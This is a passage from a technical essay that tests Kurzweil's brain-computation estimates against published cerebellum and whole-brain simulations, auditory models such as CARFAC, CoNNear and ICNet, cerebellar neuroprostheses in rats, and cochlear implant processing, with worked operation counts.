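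The comparison is misleading because K ran far below its peak speed during the simulation. Of the 578 seconds, the program spent about 150 updating neurons, 225 working out their synaptic inputs and 202 passing signals between nodes. Passing signals involves hardly any arithmetic, and working out synaptic inputs doesn't involve much either. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its targets, fetches the strength of each connection from memory and adds it to a running total. The processor can do the addition far faster than the memory can supply the numbers, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

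Yamaura and colleagues did not publish a count of the operations K performed, but an estimate exists for Shoubu. The cat-scale program performed about 68 trillion operations a second, 2.6 percent of the peak capacity of the processors it used. Since it took 0.8 seconds to simulate one second, the arithmetic per neuron was:

68 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.8 seconds ÷ 10^9 neurons = 5.4 × 10^4 operations

That comes to 3.7 × 10^15 operations per simulated second for the 69 billion neurons of a human cerebellum. By this measure, Kurzweil's figure is about five times too low, a gap well within the uncertainty of his unsourced starting figure.

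The Shoubu count also makes it possible to estimate where the factor of 10,000 comes from. At 1,000 updates per simulated second, Shoubu performed about 54 operations for each neuron at each update. If K's program did the same amount of arithmetic per update, but with 10,000 updates per simulated second, the total was:

68.6 × 10^9 neurons × 10^4 updates × 54 operations = 3.7 × 10^16 operations

At peak speed, K could have performed 6.5 × 10^18 operations in 578 seconds, so by this estimate the program used about 0.6 percent of the machine's capacity. On that basis, the gap between K's result and Kurzweil's figure comes from unused capacity (a factor of about 175), the shorter time step (a factor of 10), and the extra arithmetic per update (a factor of about 5).

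Only the last of these clearly counts against Kurzweil's estimate. The group had already simulated the same reflex on Shoubu with steps of one millisecond, so the task doesn't seem to need the finer step. The unused capacity depends on how well the program suits the computer. Both programs simulated much the same kind of circuit, but the one on Shoubu used several times as large a share of its hardware.

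K also allows a rough check on Kurzweil's hardware forecast. It had almost exactly the 10^16 he allowed for the whole brain, but it was hundreds of times too slow to simulate the cerebellum alone in real time, even with simple neurons that couldn't learn. Yet K's capacity was about three times what the arithmetic required at millisecond steps. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out 10^16 as a count of operations, but it shows that a supercomputer with that capacity can be far too slow in practice.

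### Adding the cerebral cortex

A cerebellum simulation is of little use for estimating the computing power needed to simulate the cerebral cortex unless both are simulated in the same way. Igarashi's group did this on K, using the same simulator to model 6.04 billion cortical neurons with 24.5 trillion synapses. That run used 63,504 nodes and took 322 seconds per simulated second, again with steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

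Multiplying nodes by seconds gives the total machine time, which can be divided by the number of neurons or synapses. Each neuron in the cortical model took nearly five times as much machine time as one in the cerebellum model, but each synapse took less than a tenth as much, because the cortical model had about 4,000 synapses per neuron. Scaling up from the cerebellum model by number of neurons would therefore have underestimated the cortical model's machine time about fivefold, and scaling by number of synapses would have overestimated it about tenfold.

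At these rates, simulating the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take slightly more machine time than simulating the whole cerebellum. Nearly all the brain's neurons are in the cortex or the cerebellum, so simulating the whole brain would take a little over twice as much machine time as simulating the cerebellum. If the number of operations is proportional to machine time, Shoubu's count implies about 8 × 10^15 operations per simulated second for the brain. This is eight times Kurzweil's cerebellum-based estimate and slightly below his cautious figure.

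### Whole-brain runs

In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Lu, Zeng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors in China. They used brain scans to set how many neurons each part of the brain had and how strongly the parts were connected. They updated the neurons every simulated millisecond. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

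The processors had a combined peak of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 9 trillion FLOP/s each. Lu and colleagues measured how many operations each processor performed per second during different steps of the simulation. The fastest step, calculating the currents flowing into neurons, reached about 150 billion per processor, less than 2 percent of the peak. Collecting signals from other neurons ran at 2 to 5 billion, at most about 0.05 percent of the peak.

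This is because memory could not supply numbers fast enough to keep the processors fully busy. Each processor could fetch about a trillion bytes a second from its memory, enough for 250 billion four-byte numbers. To stay fully busy, it would have had to perform 36 operations on each number, but adding one incoming signal to a total takes only one or two. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded that memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

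Lu and colleagues compared their model's activity with brain scans of a person doing a visual evaluation task and found a correlation of over 0.65. They had adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses to make its activity follow scan data, so this is weak evidence that the model could do the task. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, considered the work an important computational milestone but thought such experiments could describe the brain only "in broad strokes".

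Yamaura and colleagues had expected K's successor, Fugaku, to run their simulator in real time because they thought it would have 100 times K's computing capability. A hundredfold gain would still have left the cerebellum simulation running nearly six times slower than real time, unless the program also used the machine more efficiently. RIKEN Center for Computational Science's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes a Fugaku simulation of the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum together, with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, that reproduced rhythms found in a resting brain. It also forecasts that whole-brain simulation will be feasible for mice by 2030 and for other primates by 2040, and that a human brain would then need roughly ten times more computing power.

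### The cost of more detailed neurons

All these models treat a neuron as a single electrical compartment. In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Yamazaki presented a much more detailed simulation. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), it covered the whole cortex of a mouse, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and included the neurons' branches. Yamazaki called it "only the first step".

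The run used most of Fugaku. Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, a blog post, put the slowdown at about 32, and a later paper on the CerebroSim simulator gives an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the arithmetic performed. If both figures describe the same run, each of the 9 million neurons took:

7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 seconds ÷ 9 × 10^6 neurons = 2.6 × 10^10 operations per simulated second

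That is nearly half a million times the arithmetic per neuron in the cat-scale cerebellum. Judging by the K runs, comparing cortical neurons with granule cells accounts for only a factor of about five. Most of the rest must come from the added detail. Simulating a human brain's 86 billion neurons in this much detail would take about 2 × 10^21 operations per simulated second, around twice Dettmers's original estimate.

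The level of detail therefore matters far more than any scaling factor in Kurzweil's method, and nobody has shown which level is right. Zanichelli and colleagues listed which biological details a faithful simulation needs as one of the field's main unsolved problems. Wang and Aimone expected that adding learning, random variation at synapses and realistic branches could increase the computation required far beyond what conventional supercomputers can handle, though they said they could only speculate about how much.

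### CerebroSim

The largest of these simulations by number of synapses dates from September 2026. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1 percent of the nodes' combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Much of the team's work went into moving and storing data. A message carrying neural signals averaged only 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so the program bundled messages that were going the same way. It also made use of the time signals take to travel along real nerve fibres. If a signal wasn't due for another 50 steps, the program could send it early and keep calculating in the meantime.

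CerebroSim's sustained speed is more than twice Kurzweil's 10^16, but this doesn't show whether his figure is too low, because Feng and colleagues didn't report how much slower than real time the simulation ran. They gave the computing time for the main part of the run, about 2,900 seconds, but not the amount of brain activity it covered. At the sustained speed, the machine would have performed about 7 × 10^19 operations in that time. Each simulated second would therefore have taken about 7 × 10^19 operations if the run covered one second of activity, or about 7 × 10^17 if it covered 100 seconds.

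Feng and colleagues simulated the brain at rest, without any task, in a normal version and an epileptic one. They published plots of the firing times of 5,638 neurons in a part of the cortex that handles touch. In the epileptic version, the firing was more clustered and less stable. They described the difference as consistent with a poorly regulated network, but they didn't compare the plots with recordings from patients.

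The model couldn't learn because its synapses were fixed. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought biologists didn't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain. Fixed synapses also let the program use less memory, since it can regenerate a neuron's connections from a random-number formula each time the neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. The formula can't reproduce changes that come from experience, so a version of CerebroSim that learned would have to store the synapses that change.

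## Newer hearing models tested against listeners and recorded neurons

Hearing researchers can test their models more thoroughly than the builders of brain-scale simulations, who had few ways to check whether their models did what a brain does. They can measure how the ear responds to a tone, record from neurons further along the pathway and ask people what they heard. Since Watts's early work, they have compared models with all three kinds of evidence. Some have also published enough detail for others to count the operations their programs perform and so check Kurzweil's figure of 10^11 cps for locating sounds.

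### Filter models of the cochlea

Richard Lyon, the engineer whose filter design Watts had modified, later developed a fuller model of the cochlea, CARFAC (cascade of asymmetric resonators with fast-acting compression). Like Watts's software, it passes sound along a chain of filters, each of which rings at its own frequency. It imitates the ear's amplification by letting the ringing from faint sounds last longer and build up, and by damping the ringing from loud ones. Part of this control of the damping reacts instantly to movement in a single channel. The rest averages the model's output over periods of 2 to 128 milliseconds and spreads the effect to neighbouring channels.

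Xu, Thakur and colleagues (2018), in *A FPGA Implementation of the CAR-FAC Cochlear Model*, built a 70-channel version on a reprogrammable chip and tested it with tones and clicks. A 50-decibel range of input produced an output range of only about 15 decibels. The peak response fell at the right place along the simulated membrane for tones from 500 to 8,000 Hz, and the tuning became less sharp as sounds got louder, as it does in a living ear. Lyon reported in 2011 that the chain of filters also closely fits data on how well people detect tones in noise, with fewer adjustable parameters than rival designs.

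According to Xu and colleagues, a 2016 comparison of seven cochlea models found that CARFAC agreed very well with biological recordings and needed reasonably little computation. Sarah Verhulst of Ghent University, who worked on that comparison, later co-wrote a paper criticising models of this type for adding distortion of their own.

Lyon, Schonberger and colleagues (2024), in *The CARFAC v2 Cochlear Model in Matlab, NumPy, and JAX*, fixed one such fault, a spurious constant offset in the movement of the simulated membrane. They also changed the simulated hair cells so that the output follows the individual cycles of a 3,000 Hz tone about half as strongly, which they thought might be more realistic. They added a setting that imitates hearing loss by weakening the amplification in chosen channels, but had not calibrated it against patients.

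Lyon mainly wanted an efficient way for machines to analyse sound, and he wrote in his textbook on the model that physical accuracy was not one of his goals. At Google, the model processed thousands of hours of audio a day, according to his paper *Using a Cascade of Asymmetric Resonators with Fast-Acting Compression*. Engineers still use it this way. *Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* (2026) applies a 64-channel version to machinery sounds and underwater recordings.

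### CoNNear, a network that copies another model

Transmission-line models represent the cochlea more faithfully. They treat its membrane as a row of connected sections, like weights joined by springs, and solve the equations for a wave travelling along them. They are slow because each section's movement depends on the sections before it, so a computer can't calculate them all at once.

Baby, Van Den Broucke and Verhulst (2020), in *A convolutional neural-network model of human cochlear mechanics and filter tuning*, trained a neural network called CoNNear to copy one of these models, a transmission-line model with 1,000 sections. They ran 2,310 spoken English sentences through the model and adjusted the network until it produced nearly the same movement at 201 points along the membrane in response to the same sentences.

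The tests used clicks and pure tones, which were not in the training material. For tones up to 4,000 Hz and below 80 decibels, CoNNear's error was under 5 percent of the original model's peak response. The error was larger for louder and higher tones, because all the training speech was at 70 decibels and most of the energy in speech is below 5,000 Hz. When a person hears tones of 2,000 and 2,400 Hz together, the cochlea generates a third tone at 1,600 Hz, which a microphone in the ear canal can detect. CoNNear also produced this tone, and up to about 60 decibels its strength grew with loudness much as it does in people.

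Most of these scores measure agreement with another model, although Baby and colleagues also compared the sharpness of CoNNear's tuning with estimates from people. Even a perfect copy of the transmission-line model would reproduce its errors about the ear. Researchers are still correcting such models, as in *Short-wave admittance correction for a time-domain cochlear transmission line model* (2026).

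On a laptop, the transmission-line model took 25 seconds to process about 52 milliseconds of sound, or about 480 times the sound's duration. CoNNear took 0.236 seconds, 107 times faster but still too slow for live use. On a graphics processor, CoNNear took 7.27 milliseconds, about a seventh of the sound's duration.

Later versions cover more of the ear, and some are used to develop hearing aids. *A convolutional neural-network framework for modelling auditory sensory cells and synapses* (2021) added hair cells and their connections to the auditory nerve. *dCoNNear* (2025) redesigned the network for developing hearing aids, again training it on the output of conventional models. In *Subjective Evaluation of DNN AND Auditory-Model-Based Hearing-Loss Compensation* (2026), researchers measured each participant's hearing, retrained a copy of the cochlea network to match it, and used the copy to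 train a hearing-aid program. The participants then judged the program, so the study tested the hearing aid rather than the cochlea network.

### A network fitted to recordings from the midbrain

Engineers can build a cochlea model by hand because the cochlea has only a few stages, each made of similar parts. The auditory brain is much more varied, so Drakopoulos, Pellatt and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling neural coding in the auditory midbrain with high resolution and accuracy*, fitted a neural network, ICNet, to recordings. They recorded from 512 channels in the inferior colliculus of each of nine anaesthetised gerbils while playing the animals more than ten hours of speech, music, noise and artificial sounds. ICNet predicts from the sound alone how many nerve impulses each channel will pick up in each 1.3-millisecond interval. Most of the network is common to all nine animals, and each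 animal has its own small output stage.

No model can predict neurons perfectly, because their response to the same sound varies slightly each time. The researchers therefore scored ICNet on explainable variance, the part of the variation in the response that recurs when the same sound is repeated. On sounds that were not in its training data, ICNet captured 91.5 percent of this variance for speech in quiet, 83.6 percent for music and for speech in noise, and only 64.4 percent for high-pitched "moving ripples", artificial sounds whose frequency pattern keeps shifting. These figures pool all the recording channels. Scores for single channels were lower and varied widely.

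ICNet also reproduced some well-known effects, such as how neurons adjust their sensitivity to match the loudness of their surroundings. Three minutes of recordings were enough to adapt it to a new animal. The evidence for ICNet is much stronger than the evidence Watts had for his models of the same region, because readers can see how far its predictions were from the measured activity.

The model lacks much of what the inferior colliculus does. Each channel picks up several neurons at once, so ICNet can't reproduce patterns that appear only in single cells. The gerbils were unconscious, so the recordings show no effects of attention. Both ears always received the same sound, so the network never learned to use differences between them. Drakopoulos and colleagues thought a separate module could add this ability, but without one ICNet can't perform the task for which Kurzweil gave his figure.

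ICNet simulated 420 milliseconds of activity in 49 milliseconds on a workstation processor, 8.6 times faster than real time. Imitating the midbrain brought little or no benefit when the researchers used ICNet's internal signals as input to a small program that identifies speech sounds. The program did about as well with an ordinary spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each frequency over time, which takes far less computing to produce.

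### Networks trained to do a listener's job

Another approach is to train a network on a task people do, such as locating a sound, and then test it in experiments designed for people. Nobody tells the network which cues to use or shows it human answers. If it makes the same mistakes as people, the mistakes probably come from the task and the signals the ear provides.

In *Deep neural network models of sound localization*, Francl and McDermott (2022) compared neural networks with human listeners. According to Analytics India Magazine's *This new AI model can tell where the sound came from*, the team tried about 1,500 network designs, kept the best ten and trained them on more than 400 sounds in simulated rooms. Like people, the networks relied on differences in arrival time between the ears at low frequencies and on loudness differences at high ones. They also gave extra weight to the start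 of a sound, which arrives before its echoes, and had trouble locating several sounds at once. Networks trained without echoes, noise or natural sounds behaved less like people.

The 2022 networks were trained with only five rooms. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) simulated 2,000 combinations of room and listener position and used more than 12,000 recordings of everyday sounds for training. They also gave the networks more realistic input, the simulated impulses of 32,000 nerve fibres per ear.

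The researchers wanted to know how much hearing depends on the exact timing of impulses in the auditory nerve. Its fibres tend to fire at the same point in each cycle of a sound wave, which is called phase locking. In non-human mammals, the upper limit for phase locking is 3,000 to 5,000 Hz. The researchers trained separate networks in which phase locking began to fail at 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz, and checked which ones behaved most like people.

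For the main localisation test, 11 people sat in front of 95 loudspeakers. One played an everyday sound while nine others played noise, and the listener had to identify the speaker playing the sound. The sound's level ranged from 13.6 decibels below the combined noise to 13.6 above it. The networks did the same task in a simulated copy of the room. Networks with timing up to 1,000 or 3,000 Hz located sounds in noise nearly as well as the listeners, except when the noise was loudest. Lowering the timing limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz increased the average error by 6.4 degrees.

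Other networks processed two-second clips of speech in noise to identify the middle word, from a list of 794, and the speaker, from 433. Human listeners got between 25 and 80 percent of the words right, depending on which of 43 types of background noise was used. The networks did worse in the same backgrounds as people, and their scores accounted for about 95 percent of the explainable variation in the human scores. Precise timing made little difference to word recognition. Accuracy was 2.1 percentage points lower with the 50 Hz limit than with the 3,000 Hz limit, compared with a drop of 10.5 points for recognising voices.

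### Where networks and listeners differed

At the loudest noise levels, people located sounds better than every network did. Saddler and McDermott thought the networks sometimes reported the position of the noise instead of the target sound. A person told to find a barking dog knows to ignore the hiss, but the networks had to learn from examples which sound was the target.

Some networks were more sensitive to ITDs than people are. People can use the ITD of a pure tone only up to about 1,500 Hz, but the network with a 3,000 Hz limit could still detect ITD changes of about 20 microseconds in tones of 2,500 Hz. In the brain, signals from each ear cross several synapses before they meet, and each crossing blurs their timing. The researchers redesigned the network to process each ear separately at first, with some loss of timing precision. The redesigned network lost the extra sensitivity but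 located everyday sounds just as well as before.

The networks with the poorest timing also recognised voices too easily after the researchers raised or lowered the pitch. They had never learned to rely on pitch, so changing it hardly affected them. The comparison with human listeners covers only the pattern of errors, because the networks had been trained on the voices they identified, while the listeners identified celebrities, and there is no way to make the two sets of voices equally familiar.

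Even the best networks did only part of what a listener does. Each handled either sound location or speech. The sounds to be located never moved, the vocabulary was only 794 words, and no network could selectively follow one voice among several.

Work since then has filled some of these gaps:

- *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025) describes a localisation network that gives a range of possible directions with their probabilities. How sure it is of an answer resembles how sure people are.
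- *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* (2025) deals with the fact that nobody gives an infant the correct direction of every sound. A simple built-in circuit, modelled on the lateral superior olive, can roughly tell left from right, and its rough verdicts train a larger network.
- Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) took up auditory attention, with a simulated cochlea again supplying the input.

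*Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* (2024) used networks trained only to recognise speech to predict the firing of neurons in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys. For some neurons, the networks' internal signals accounted for nearly all of the explainable variance. *What and where manifolds emerge and align with perception* (Chen, Yang and Wang, 2026) found that networks trained only to locate sounds had also learned to separate them by type of voice and amount of echo. This complicates any estimate that assigns one task to one share of the brain, because a system built for one task may do part of another without extra computation.

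More training may not remove all the differences between these models and people. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* (2025), which uses the same kind of network, acknowledges that significant differences remain.

### Operations per second

Xu and colleagues published every equation in their version of CARFAC, so it is possible to estimate the arithmetic. For each channel and sample, the filter and its gain adjustment take about 20 operations, the control of damping about 10, and the hair cell about 20. The slower gain control adds a few more, since it updates less often. Allowing 60 in total:

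70 channels × 44,100 samples × 60 operations = 1.9 × 10^8 FLOP/s for one ear

The 49 multiplying units used on the chip could together perform about 1.2 × 10^10 multiplications a second. Estimating the model's computing requirement from that peak capacity would overstate it more than sixtyfold.

CoNNear needs much more. It has eight layers, and the last accounts for over half the work. That layer combines 256 internal signals, each with 10,000 values a second, into 201 outputs, using filters 64 steps long:

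256 × 201 × 64 × 10,000 × 2 operations = 6.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s

The other seven layers bring the total to 1.2 × 10^11, or 1.5 × 10^11 if the program processes sound in short overlapping pieces, as it did in the tests. The same method gives 3.5 × 10^10 for ICNet with the output stage for one animal.

CoNNear therefore performs over 600 times as much arithmetic as CARFAC to model the same organ. It may also perform more than the slower transmission-line model it copies. That model updates 1,000 sections 100,000 times per simulated second, or 10^8 updates in total, and each update would have to take about 1,200 operations to match CoNNear's total. CoNNear is faster mainly because a processor can do many of its operations at the same time.

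ICNet covers the ear and several stages of the brain, yet it needs less than a third of CoNNear's arithmetic because it produces predictions only 763 times a second, while CoNNear produces 20,000 values a second for each point on the membrane. The number of neurons has little effect on the amount of arithmetic, since another 512 recording channels would add less than 1 percent to ICNet's total.

Only the task-trained networks have matched people at locating sounds, and their computing needs are the hardest to estimate. The main text of Saddler and McDermott's paper gives training times but not the layer sizes needed to count operations. Their localisation networks typically trained in under 48 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, using 6.4 million one-second scenes. An A100 can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^14 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so training took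 at most about 4 × 10^12 operations per scene. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the network, so running it takes at most about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The true figure is probably several times lower, since processors rarely reach their peak.

That limit leaves out the simulated ears. The researchers got much the same results with a simplified ear, which has two filtering steps for each of 50 channels. If a program performs these steps directly, each takes:

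2 ears × 50 channels × 50,000 samples × 2,500 filter steps × 2 operations = 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s

The ears would then need 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and the whole system would need between that and about 1.5 × 10^12. Kurzweil's figure of 10^11 is within this range. Multiplying the range by his scaling factor of 1,000 gives 5 × 10^13 to 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The true requirement could be below the lower end, however. Two 70-channel CARFAC ears need about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and comparing their outputs at 60 different delays would take about as much again, so a simple program could estimate direction with less than 10^9 FLOP/s. Nobody has shown that such a program would cope with noise and echoes as well as a person. Until someone publishes an operation count for a system that does, 10^11 FLOP/s is a reasonable guess for human-level localisation, though it could be wrong by a factor of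 ten or more in either direction.

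## Experiments in which a device stands in for the tissue

Researchers usually test a model of a brain region by comparing its output with recordings or with people's test scores. The comparison covers only the features they decide to measure, so a model can match all of them and still leave out something that other parts of the brain need. It is harder to pass a replacement test, in which a device takes over from a piece of tissue in a living animal or person and sends its output to the nerve cells further along the pathway. If the animal or person then behaves as before, the rest of the nervous system must have been able to use that output. The result still covers only the behaviour that the researchers check.

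Both of the systems behind Kurzweil's estimates have been tested this way in some form. The evidence comes from a handful of anaesthetised rats for the cerebellum and from more than a million people with cochlear implants for hearing.

### A model cerebellum connected to a rat

The European project ReNaChip aimed to build a chip that could replace one learning function of the brain. It chose eyelid conditioning, the task that the Texas group had simulated. *Behavioral rehabilitation of the eye closure reflex in senescent rats* (2011) describes an early version, in which two recording electrodes and one stimulating electrode linked a computer to an anaesthetised rat.

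The anaesthetic disabled the rat's own circuit, so the rat didn't blink at a puff of air and couldn't learn to blink at a tone. The researchers could therefore attribute every blink to the device without having to damage the cerebellum.

*A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues, 2014) analyses an experiment of this kind on one rat. One electrode array recorded the tone signal in the pontine nuclei, where the mossy fibres begin, and another electrode recorded the puff signal in the inferior olive. The computer triggered blinks by stimulating the facial nucleus, which holds the motor neurons for the eyelid.

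The model between those electrodes had only one number that changed with learning, *w*. When the program detected a tone, it started a signal that fell steadily from 1 to 0.5 over 350 milliseconds, and it triggered a blink if

*w* × signal < 0.2

At the starting value of *w* = 0.5, the product never drops below 0.25, so there is no blink. When *w* is 0.25, the signal only has to fall to 0.8, which takes 140 milliseconds. Each puff detected shortly after a tone lowered *w*, and each tone without a puff raised it. The blink therefore came earlier as training went on, and disappeared when the puffs stopped.

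The rat had 190 trials with both tone and puff. It first blinked on trial 29, and on trial 118 it first blinked early enough to anticipate the puff. In the tone-only trials that followed, the well-timed blinks stopped after 30 trials and the late ones after about 100.

The program detected only 38 percent of the puffs and registered about 1.2 false ones a second. The background activity of the inferior olive also rose during training and fell afterwards, which could have produced some of the apparent learning by itself. To check, Herreros and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with the olive's signals shuffled within each trial, so that they were no longer related to the tone. The model still produced a few blinks, but clearly fewer than in the rat.

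### The chip in three rats

*A VLSI field-programmable mixed-signal array to perform neural signal processing* (Bamford, Hogri and colleagues, 2012) describes putting a similar model on a chip and testing it on recordings from a rat. *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (Hogri, Bamford and colleagues, 2015) reports connecting the chip to three anaesthetised rats. The chip had a single adjustable synapse, whereas the same learning in a real cerebellum may involve hundreds of thousands or even millions.

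In these experiments the puff began 300 milliseconds after the tone.

| | Rat 15 | Rat 20 | Rat 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones detected | 71% | 40% | 55% |
| Puffs detected | 93% | 29% | 43% |
| Trials with tone and puff | 145 | 145 | 60 |
| Blink rate in last third of training | 45% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Average start of blink after tone | 313 ms | 342 ms | 169 ms |
| Last blink in tone-only trials | 5th trial | 17th trial | Still 10% at the end |

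The chip learned best in rat 15, where Hogri and colleagues recorded the puff signal from the trigeminal nucleus, an earlier and clearer source than the inferior olive. In rat 21, the chip registered almost one false puff a second. These false signals made the blinks come too early and kept them from disappearing when the real puffs stopped.

The rats never blinked without stimulation from the device. Hogri and colleagues also found no steady change in how well the chip detected the two signals, so learning elsewhere in the rats' brains probably doesn't explain the results. The speed of learning isn't evidence for the model, because the researchers set the chip to learn within 60 trials, while a rat normally needs 300 to 500.

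The chip didn't fully restore even this one skill. An intact animal starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff. In rats 15 and 20, the average blink started 13 and 42 milliseconds after the puff, too late to protect the eye. Hogri and colleagues had expected roughly this timing, because their chip lacked a delay that the earlier models had.

The chip's output was also very simple. A real cerebellum controls how fast and how far the eyelid closes, but the chip sent a burst of pulses of fixed length and strength directly to the facial nucleus, so the rest of the nervous system had to use only one kind of message, a command to blink. The input was harder, because the chip had to learn from the noisy activity of living neurons. Hogri and colleagues expected the signals to be harder to detect in an awake animal and wrote that the system should not count as a full restoration of cerebellar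 function. Nobody tested whether such a device could learn several responses at once or coordinate them.

Hogri and colleagues compared their cerebellar chip with devices for the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Those devices copy the signals for something an animal has already learned, but they can't learn anything new. The chip can learn, though it has none of the skills stored in the tissue it replaces.

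### The computing power needed for one blink

The program that Herreros and colleagues used ran in steps of 2 milliseconds, or 500 steps a second. If each step takes ten operations, the model needs about 5,000 operations per second. Filtering the electrode signals takes much more computation. Bamford and colleagues sampled four channels about 14,000 times a second each, and their chain of simple filters would take roughly 6 × 10^5 operations per second on an ordinary processor.

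Kurzweil's figure for the Texas simulation was 10^8 calculations per second, 20,000 times the figure for this model of the same kind of learning. The Texas simulation also reproduced the activity of each cell type and predicted the effects of lesions, neither of which is necessary to trigger a blink.

The figure of 5,000 measures the computation needed for one response to one tone. Treating it as the requirement for the whole cerebellum and scaling up by weight would imply that the entire brain needs only 50,000 operations per second, which is absurd.

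More recent projects have not repeated the replacement test. *Artificial cerebellum on FPGA* (2024) describes a circuit simulation with 9,504 neurons and 240,484 synapses, nearly as large as the early Texas model. It runs in real time on a reprogrammable chip and uses less than 0.6 watts. Its developers suggest it for future implants but have only tested it controlling a machine. In *Effective cerebellar neuroprosthetic control after stroke* (2025), rats controlled a device with signals from their own cerebellums, so the device relied on that tissue rather than replacing it.

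### What a cochlear implant computes

A cochlear implant replaces the first stage of the auditory pathway. A processor worn outside the head turns sound into instructions for a row of electrodes inside the cochlea, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly. The user's brain does all the later processing.

The Advanced Combination Encoder (ACE), made by the company Cochlear, is one of the most widely used programs for this. *Speech and music source separation for cochlear implant users* (2026) lists its steps. The processor takes 16,000 samples a second and evens out the loudness. It then measures the energy in 22 frequency bands, one for each electrode. It typically picks the eight strongest bands and compresses their levels into the narrow range that the nerve can handle. The eight electrodes fire one after another, and the cycle repeats.

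According to *Modelling speech reception thresholds and their improvements due to spatial noise reduction*, a typical setting repeats this cycle 900 times a second and analyses 128 samples each time with a fast Fourier transform. By the usual rule, a transform of that size takes about 5 × 128 × 7 = 4,480 operations. Allowing another 1,000 for all the other steps gives:

5,480 operations × 900 cycles = 4.9 × 10^6 operations per second

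That is about a fortieth of what the 70-channel CARFAC model needs for one ear, and less than 1/20,000 of what CoNNear needs.

### How well implant users hear

Implants work best for speech in quiet surroundings. *Updated Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults* (2026) cites a review in which the average word-recognition score rose from 8.2 percent with hearing aids to 53.9 percent with an implant. Among adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak, 82 percent improved by at least 15 percentage points.

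Words are easier to recognise in sentences because listeners can guess some of them from the others. In *DNN-Based Noise Reduction Significantly Improves Bimodal Benefit in Background Noise* (2025), 11 users recognised 78 percent of the words in sentences in quiet, but only 39 percent with several other people talking in the background.

Cochlear implants are much worse at conveying pitch. People with normal hearing can distinguish notes less than a tenth of a semitone apart, while many implant users struggle to follow a melody. *Overcoming the Challenge of Singing Among Cochlear Implant Users* (2025) reports that some users hear music as unpleasant or as noise.

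Implant users also have trouble locating sounds, the task for which Kurzweil gave his figure of 10^11. *Bimodal Cochlear Implants* (2025) cites a study in which people with two implants were off by 29 degrees on average, compared with 5 degrees for people of similar age with normal hearing. *Benefits of bilateral cochlear implantation in children* (2026), a review, reports errors of 20 to 30 degrees with two implants and 35 to 45 with one.

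### Limits of the electrodes, the program and the brain

A faster processor would not remove most of these problems. In *Rethinking Cochlear Implants* (2026), Rosskothen‐Kuhl and Schnupp argue that the main obstacle to finer frequency resolution is the contact between the electrodes and the nerve. The electrodes sit in a salty fluid that conducts electricity well, so current meant for one group of nerve fibres spreads to neighbouring groups. An implant has 12 to 24 electrodes, but users can often distinguish only about eight channels, or perhaps 12 to 16 if the electrodes lie closer to the nerve.

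Direct stimulation also narrows the ear's huge range of loudness. The usable range for electrical pulses is only 8 to 20 decibels, so the strongest useful pulse carries roughly 6 to 100 times as much energy as the weakest.

Some of the pitch detail is lost in the implant's sound-processing program. *Place and Temporal Cues in Cochlear Implant Pitch and Melody Perception* reports that the narrowest filters in one such program, ACE, are spaced 122 Hz apart. Middle C and the next key on a piano are about 16 Hz apart, so they produce nearly the same pattern across the electrodes. The processor could use finer filters, but current spread would blur much of the extra detail.

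ACE also fires its pulses at a fixed rate, so their timing doesn't follow the individual cycles of the sound wave. Changing the pulse rate to match the sound would help only with low notes. De Groote, Macherey and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Pitch Perception of Multi-Channel Stimuli by Cochlear-Implant Users*, tested eight people and found that pitch rose with the pulse rate only up to 200 to 300 pulses a second, a limit that researchers don't fully understand.

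Better timing might do more for locating sounds. Rosskothen‐Kuhl and Schnupp report that rats with two implants can detect differences in arrival time as well as rats with normal hearing, provided the pulses are precisely timed. They suspect that people do worse because their brains have learned to ignore this cue after years of misleading pulses. If they are right, the remedy is precisely timed pulses, which should take little extra arithmetic. They have not yet shown that this works in people.

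How well people hear with a cochlear implant also depends on how well the brain adapts to it. In *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, neural networks trained on simulated implant signals did about as well as the best human users. To recognise half the words, they still needed a speech-to-noise ratio about 8 decibels higher than networks with normal input did. That gap is an estimate of the loss caused by the implant and its contact with the nerve. Most users do worse than these networks, and the study suggests that incomplete adaptation to the implant's signals is a major reason.

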